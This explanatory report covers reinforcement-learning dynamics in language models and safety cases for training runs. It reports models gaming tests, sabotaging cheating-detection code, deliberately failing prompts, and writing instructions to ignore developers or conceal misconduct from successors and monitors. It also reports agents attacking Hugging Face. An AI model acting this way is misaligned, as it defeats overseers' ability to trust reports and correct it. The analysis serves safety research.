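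In the paper's summarization experiment, online training did better than offline training, though both used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the same comparisons, loss and number of gradient steps. GPT-4o rated the online model's summaries better than human ones 56.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the offline model's.

The proposed reason is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model is likely to be simple. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for that reward, which rules out most of the policies that offline training could choose. In standard bounds for a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the learner chose among 2²⁰ simple reward models instead of 2²⁰⁰⁰ policies, it would need only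 a hundredth as many comparisons.

Online training's advantage nearly vanished in two experiments that removed the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and checking one. With two-word summaries, an online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the online round did not help. Reward models much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as larger ones, as one would expect if checking is simple. These results support the hypothesis, although very short outputs could shrink the advantage for other reasons. The argument is weaker when a program supplies the reward, because there is no reward model to learn.

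### Tests and counterexamples from 2026

The earlier comparisons changed the loss or the content of the data along with the source of the outputs. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source separately. They trained small students to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, on text that either the student or the teacher had written.

The source of the training text had little effect on forgetting. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11 to 14 points regardless of the source. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. On a harder version of Countdown, though, on-policy text raised accuracy by 10 to 15%.

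This is good evidence that on-policy sampling doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. It is weaker evidence against the preference for nearby solutions, because the teacher's probabilities specify a single target, leaving no equally good policies to choose between. Learning rate alone is unlikely to explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result, since they compared each method's best trade-offs over a range of learning rates.

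A sequence of tasks is a harder test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent visual reasoning tasks in turn. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the model's average accuracy on the tasks fell from 59.3%, measured just after it learned each one, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The model forgot less with reinforcement learning, but it still lost a substantial part of what it had learned.

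A KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised GRPO's final average to 52.2%, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across model sizes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports only a modest effect from the standard penalty.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and answers have at most H tokens, the change in average reward on an old task is at most

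√(H·K/2)

where K is the average forward KL divergence per token, measured on the *old* task's prompts with text from the old policy. For 100-token answers, K = 0.0002 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. No such bound follows from the divergence on the new task's prompts, because a network could keep its outputs there and change them everywhere else.

The correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found must therefore depend on how training on some prompts affects the model's behavior on others. The correlation was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the coefficient between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. This coefficient was calculated across models and tasks with very different divergences, so it may understate the relationship within each model or task.

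### What a small divergence still allows

Even on the same prompts, a small KL divergence can hide a large relative change in rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand without changing the relative odds of its other answers. The reverse divergence is about 0.006 and the forward divergence about 0.001. An average over many prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them.

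Staying close to the starting model preserves its faults as well as its skills, including any tendency to pass by merely detecting the tests.

Small steps can also add up over a long run. For a bell curve of fixed width, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance its centre has moved. A hundred steps with a divergence of 0.0001 each produce a total divergence of 1 if they all go in the same direction, but only about 0.01 on average if their directions are random. The jigsaw model remained close to its original accuracy on most other tasks after more than 27,000 steps, but its training included a KL penalty, so this result doesn't show how far the model would have drifted with on-policy sampling alone.

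## What a large-model training run contains that the theories leave out

Each theory so far covers a single loop with a model, a source of data and at most one reward. A commercial training run chains many such loops, each supplying the starting model or the data for the next.

### One documented run

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a run in unusual detail. The models trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. Earlier Qwen models had written trillions of those tokens in the form of textbook passages, questions with answers, and code. A later phase of pretraining shifted the mixture towards science, mathematics and programming. The largest models then went through four more stages:

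1. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, most of them written by another model.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of long reasoning and direct answers. The model from stage 2 wrote the reasoning examples, and a filter removed the bad ones.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, some of which involve calling tools. The scores came from programs, from models that compared answers with a reference, and from models trained on human preferences.

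Scores on hard mathematics and programming fell slightly over the last two stages, and the developers accepted this in exchange for broader abilities. A theory that covers only stage 2 could not have predicted the drop.

| Feature of the run | Assumption it breaks | What existing analysis covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written text in pretraining | The data come from a fixed outside source | Mixtures of real and generated data, for simple models or unlimited samples |
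| Several stages in a row | One starting model and one objective | Very little beyond single updates |
| Several rewards | Every score is 0 or 1 | Policy gradient theorems allow any bounded total, but the success-rate recursion doesn't |
| Samples that lag behind the model | Each batch comes from the current policy | Importance weights, which become very noisy for long outputs |
| A task mixture that follows the model's progress | The prompts stay fixed | Simple selection rules, by a short calculation |
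| Tools and shared services | Separate attempts are independent | Dependence on earlier batches, but not between attempts in the same batch |

### Rewards, prompts and old samples

Summing rewards can change what GRPO learns from. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a preferred style earns a bonus of 0.01. If all eight answers in a group are correct and four have the preferred style, the standard deviation is 0.005. Dividing by it gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as in a group with four right answers, four wrong answers and no bonuses. On prompts the model has mastered, a trivial preference can therefore influence training as strongly as correctness does on other prompts.

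Developers also often drop prompts that are currently too easy or too hard. Which prompts remain then depends on θ, so the gradient of the average reward over them has its own sampling term, which ordinary training ignores. Including this term would reward the model for influencing which prompts are kept, for example by failing at hard prompts until the developer drops them.

Ignoring that term changes the objective in a way we can calculate. Suppose prompt x enters a batch with a probability proportional to q(pₓ), where pₓ is the model's current success rate on it. The average update is then proportional to

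Σ q(pₓ)∇pₓ = ∇ Σ Q(pₓ)

where Q is a function with derivative q. Training still climbs a fixed surface, but it maximizes the sum of Q(pₓ) instead of the average success rate. If the developer keeps only prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, Q is flat outside that range, so the objective gives no credit for raising a rate from 0.01 to 0.1. The reward curve also loses its usual meaning. If the developer always chose prompts that the model solves half the time, the average reward would stay at 0.5 while the model progressed from school sums to competition problems.

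Generating long answers is slow, so developers often sample on one set of machines while another set updates the model. An answer may therefore come from a version several updates old. Even without this lag, the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

In the two-answer example, lag does little harm. If the samples come from an older model with success rate p_old and the update subtracts that model's average reward, the average push on θ is p_old(1 − p_old). With p_old = 0.2 and a current success rate of 0.5, the push is 0.16 instead of 0.25, which is too small but in the right direction.

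With graded rewards, an update from old data can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose an answer earns 0.5, the older model averaged 0.3, and the current model averages 0.7. Training on the old batch makes the answer more likely because it beat the older model's average, whereas training on a fresh batch would make it less likely. Importance weights correct this on average, but clipping them to limit their noise makes the correction inexact.

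### Attempts that are not independent

The policy gradient remains correct when a model calls a search engine, but shared storage creates a problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes models in training that used an internal software repository to share notes between separate runs and improved their answers with them. OpenAI warned that this can undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent.

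GRPO relies on that assumption when it compares an answer with the rest of its group. Suppose ten agents each have a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, and all of them submit the first right answer that any of them finds. The measured success rate is then 89% instead of 20%. Either all ten agents pass or none do, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem. If only some agents read the notes, they score above the group's mean, and training reinforces reading the notes.

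The martingale arguments for retraining don't solve the problem of attempts that influence one another within a batch, because the arguments treat the examples in each new batch as separate draws from the current policy.

A model can also write part of its own later prompt. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added instructions unrelated to the task, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain the additions. Some instances of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote instructions for their successors to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour. Monitors detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from that model's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

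### When one stage prepares the next

Most of the theories take the starting model as given, but developers shape it, partly through *mid-training*, a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses higher-quality or more specialised data. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model benefits from first learning several ways to solve the same problem.

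They used Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct and 7,112 grade-school math problems. For each problem, they prompted the model with strategies from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards. They sampled 128 answers per strategy, discarded the wrong ones, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest for following the strategy. They then trained the model on up to 64 of its own solutions to each problem before starting GRPO. This is mid-training in a loose sense, because the model had already been instruction-tuned.

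Before GRPO, training on the varied solutions looked like poor preparation. The original model got 11.1% of single attempts right across six mathematics benchmarks. Training on 64 solutions per problem raised this only to 11.5%, and training on one solution per problem lowered it to 9.3%. STaR, the ordinary form of filtered self-training, reached 13.0%.

After GRPO, the order changed. RRV and colleagues report that models first trained on more varied solutions consistently beat those trained with GRPO alone and those trained with STaR followed by GRPO. Their pass@64 gains over GRPO alone ranged from 2.3% on one competition set to 6.6% on AIME 2025. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is about two problems.

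In Mroueh's recursion, the starting model matters only through its initial success rate on each problem. Judged by average success rate, STaR would have looked like the better starting point here. Coverage is a better guide, because the varied solutions slightly raised pass@64 before GRPO while STaR left it unchanged. However, the differences were only about one percentage point.

RRV and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on one policy gradient step. For a single next-token distribution, a step that rewards a token with probability p and advantage A changes its probability by

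Δp ≈ ηA·p(1 − 2p + Σⱼ pⱼ²)

where the sum runs over all tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, this is about ηAε², or 0.0001ηA when ε is 0.01. If N tokens are equally likely, it is ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N), which is 0.25ηA for two tokens and 0.19ηA for four. A model that has learned several methods therefore remains easier to change at the points where the methods diverge. When an answer fails, most of the probability that its token loses goes to the other likely tokens.

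The one-step calculation explains how varied training can keep other methods available to the model, but it covers only one update at one position with a fixed advantage. It doesn't show that those methods are useful, or what the distribution will be after a thousand updates. The researchers also conclude that reinforcement learning teaches the model to combine methods within an answer. They found such combinations in the trained models' answers, but the calculation doesn't predict them.

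### One direction in each weight matrix

Despite these complications, reinforcement learning may change the weights in a simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the weights of base models from those of their trained versions. They then split each matrix of changes ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

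Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, and changes the layer's output along one direction, u. The number σ is the size of the piece. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full change contains about 16.8 million numbers, but u, v and σ describe the largest piece with about 8,200.

The researchers kept only the largest piece of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. In experiments on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting models retained an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' performance on reasoning benchmarks. The paper reports 8 models and 7 algorithms in its abstract, but 13 and 10 in its introduction.

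The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but the paper defines its measure as the ratio of the two models' accuracies. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy scores 79.3% and has recovered 96.7% of the gain. If the base model had started at 76%, the same score would recover only 83% of the gain. The result is still striking, given how little of each matrix's change the model keeps.

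The second regularity is that the largest piece changes almost linearly during training. A linear fit had an average R² of 0.914, where 1 would be perfect. The paper's detailed calculation relates the direction u₁ at each checkpoint to the model's accuracy there. A close fit is weak evidence by itself because u₁ has thousands of entries and a run has far fewer checkpoints, although the regression method limits how freely it can combine the entries. Prediction is a better test. Cai, Cao and colleagues extrapolated the final update from early checkpoints, and report speed-ups of up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the final performance.

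Nobody has derived either observed regularity from the policy gradient. One partial explanation is that the gradient from a single token already has this simple form, because it multiplies a layer's input by an error signal. If all the inputs point in similar directions, as Tomihari found for features in the final layer, a sum over many tokens might keep roughly the same form. But gradients in supervised fine-tuning are built the same way, and neither regularity appeared there or in distillation. Those two methods changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Comparing the methods after weight changes of equal size would show whether the regularities come from reinforcement learning itself or from the small size of its changes.

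The main limitation for safety is that the experiments measured only reasoning accuracy. A direction that preserves a model's mathematics scores may not preserve its refusals or its tendency to exploit a faulty test. Extrapolating from early checkpoints also assumes that training continues as it began, so it could miss a form of cheating that first appears halfway through.

### How output entropy changes

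Developers track a model's entropy during reinforcement learning because a model that has become certain of its answers explores very little. Unlike the rank-one pattern, the effect of one update on entropy follows from a short derivation. For a single next-token distribution with probabilities pⱼ and entropy H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, raising the score of token k by a small amount s changes the entropy by

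ΔH ≈ −s·pₖ(ln pₖ + H)

Raising token k's score lowers the entropy H if the token's probability pₖ is above e^(−H) and increases H if pₖ is below that threshold. For tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 0.80 and the threshold is about 0.45, so raising the first token's score makes the model more certain, while raising either of the others makes it less certain.

A policy gradient step also lowers the scores of the other tokens. Averaging over the token that the model samples gives

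E[ΔH] ≈ −η·Cov(Aₖ, pₖ(ln pₖ + H))

where Aₖ is token k's advantage. Entropy tends to fall when the most likely tokens are also the most rewarded. If every token has the same advantage, the covariance is zero. The calculation extends to GRPO, and it suggests a way to control entropy by clipping the updates that would change it most.

Entropy is a poor indicator of what the model is learning. In the two-answer example, as the success rate rises from 0.2 to 1, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69 and then falls to zero. It also falls to zero if a faulty verifier drives the success rate down to 0. The formula covers one small step in one context, so describing how entropy changes over long runs still depends on measurement.

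### The same reward, different behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) showed that models that cheat at similar rates during training can behave very differently elsewhere.

Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks whose tests could be passed by cheating. For example, the model could end the program with a success code before the tests ran. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on evaluations of other kinds of misconduct that training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code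 12% of the time.

They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Someone looking only at the reward curves could not have told these runs from the original ones.

The two-answer model with shared features shows how a line in the prompt could have this effect. Let the log-odds of cheating be θ·φ(x) − 4, so the model initially cheats 1.8% of the time. An ordinary programming prompt has the features (1, 0), and a prompt with the permissive line has the features (1, a), where a is the strength of the second feature. Every update on a prompt with the line adds a positive multiple of (1, a) to θ, so a share 1/(1 + a²) of the rise in log-odds carries over to prompts without the line.

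Suppose training continues until the model cheats 99.3% of the time, which requires the log-odds to rise by 9. The table gives the cheating rate on prompts without the line.

| Strength of the permissive line, a | Cheating in training | Cheating without the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 4% |

This is only an analogy, because the experiment concerned the spread from cheating to other kinds of misconduct. Tomihari's decomposition could in principle describe that spread, since the prompt affects the kernel that connects one context to another. But nobody has computed the kernel for these runs, so the result remains an experimental finding. Because the experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, the 12% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces sabotage.

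### Safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. AI developers have mostly discussed them for finished models, but training itself became a concern in 2026. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. It first ran smaller-scale training to gather what it called "more evidence of alignment" (*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, Help Net Security, 2026).

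On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, but acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines call for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of the training data by people and AI agents, penalties for exploiting faulty tests, and checks on whether models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines also call for developers to attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

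卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains that a colleague outside the training team must also write a dissenting report, and that any one of several senior leaders can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in the training dynamics by removing parts of the training or resampling outputs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's outputs, including as training data or as grades for other models.

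By these accounts, the evidence consists of reviews, tests, monitoring and experiments, and none of it relies on a mathematical theory of training. The investigations of training dynamics come closest, but they explain an incident after it happens. Using smaller runs to judge a larger one assumes that behaviour changes predictably with scale. The rank-one regularity doesn't support that assumption, because it is used to extrapolate within a single run.

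Theory could make some of the requirements more precise. Suppose honest attempts at a problem succeed 20% of the time and undetected cheating always passes. While cheating is rare, the group's mean score is about 0.2, so GRPO reinforces cheating whenever it scores more than 0.2 on average. To prevent this, the grader must catch more than 80% of cheating if detected cheating scores 0, or more than 40% if it scores −1. If honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, the thresholds rise to 99% and about 50%. A safety case could compare a grader's measured detection rate with the rate needed under its penalties.

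Under the guidelines, automated graders also should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. This only partly works. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct reward for making it look innocent, but when a grader accepts a bad answer, the policy gradient step also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also said that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research and instead depended heavily on security and sandboxing. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that established safety engineering methods run into unsolved scientific problems when developers apply them to advanced AI.

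One such problem appears in the first of four claims that Apollo Research, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), wants every frontier developer to be able to make. The claim is that training did not incentivize the model to subvert its developers. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misconduct, is now examining this claim at OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six has four months and access to training checkpoints and relevant training data. It plans to publish a report on training incentives.

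The team could check whether outputs that subvert the developers earned above-average rewards. This would test for a direct incentive to subvert them, provided such outputs appeared in the samples, but it could miss subversion that the model develops from being rewarded for other outputs. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, sabotage appeared even though the rewards were for passing programming tests.
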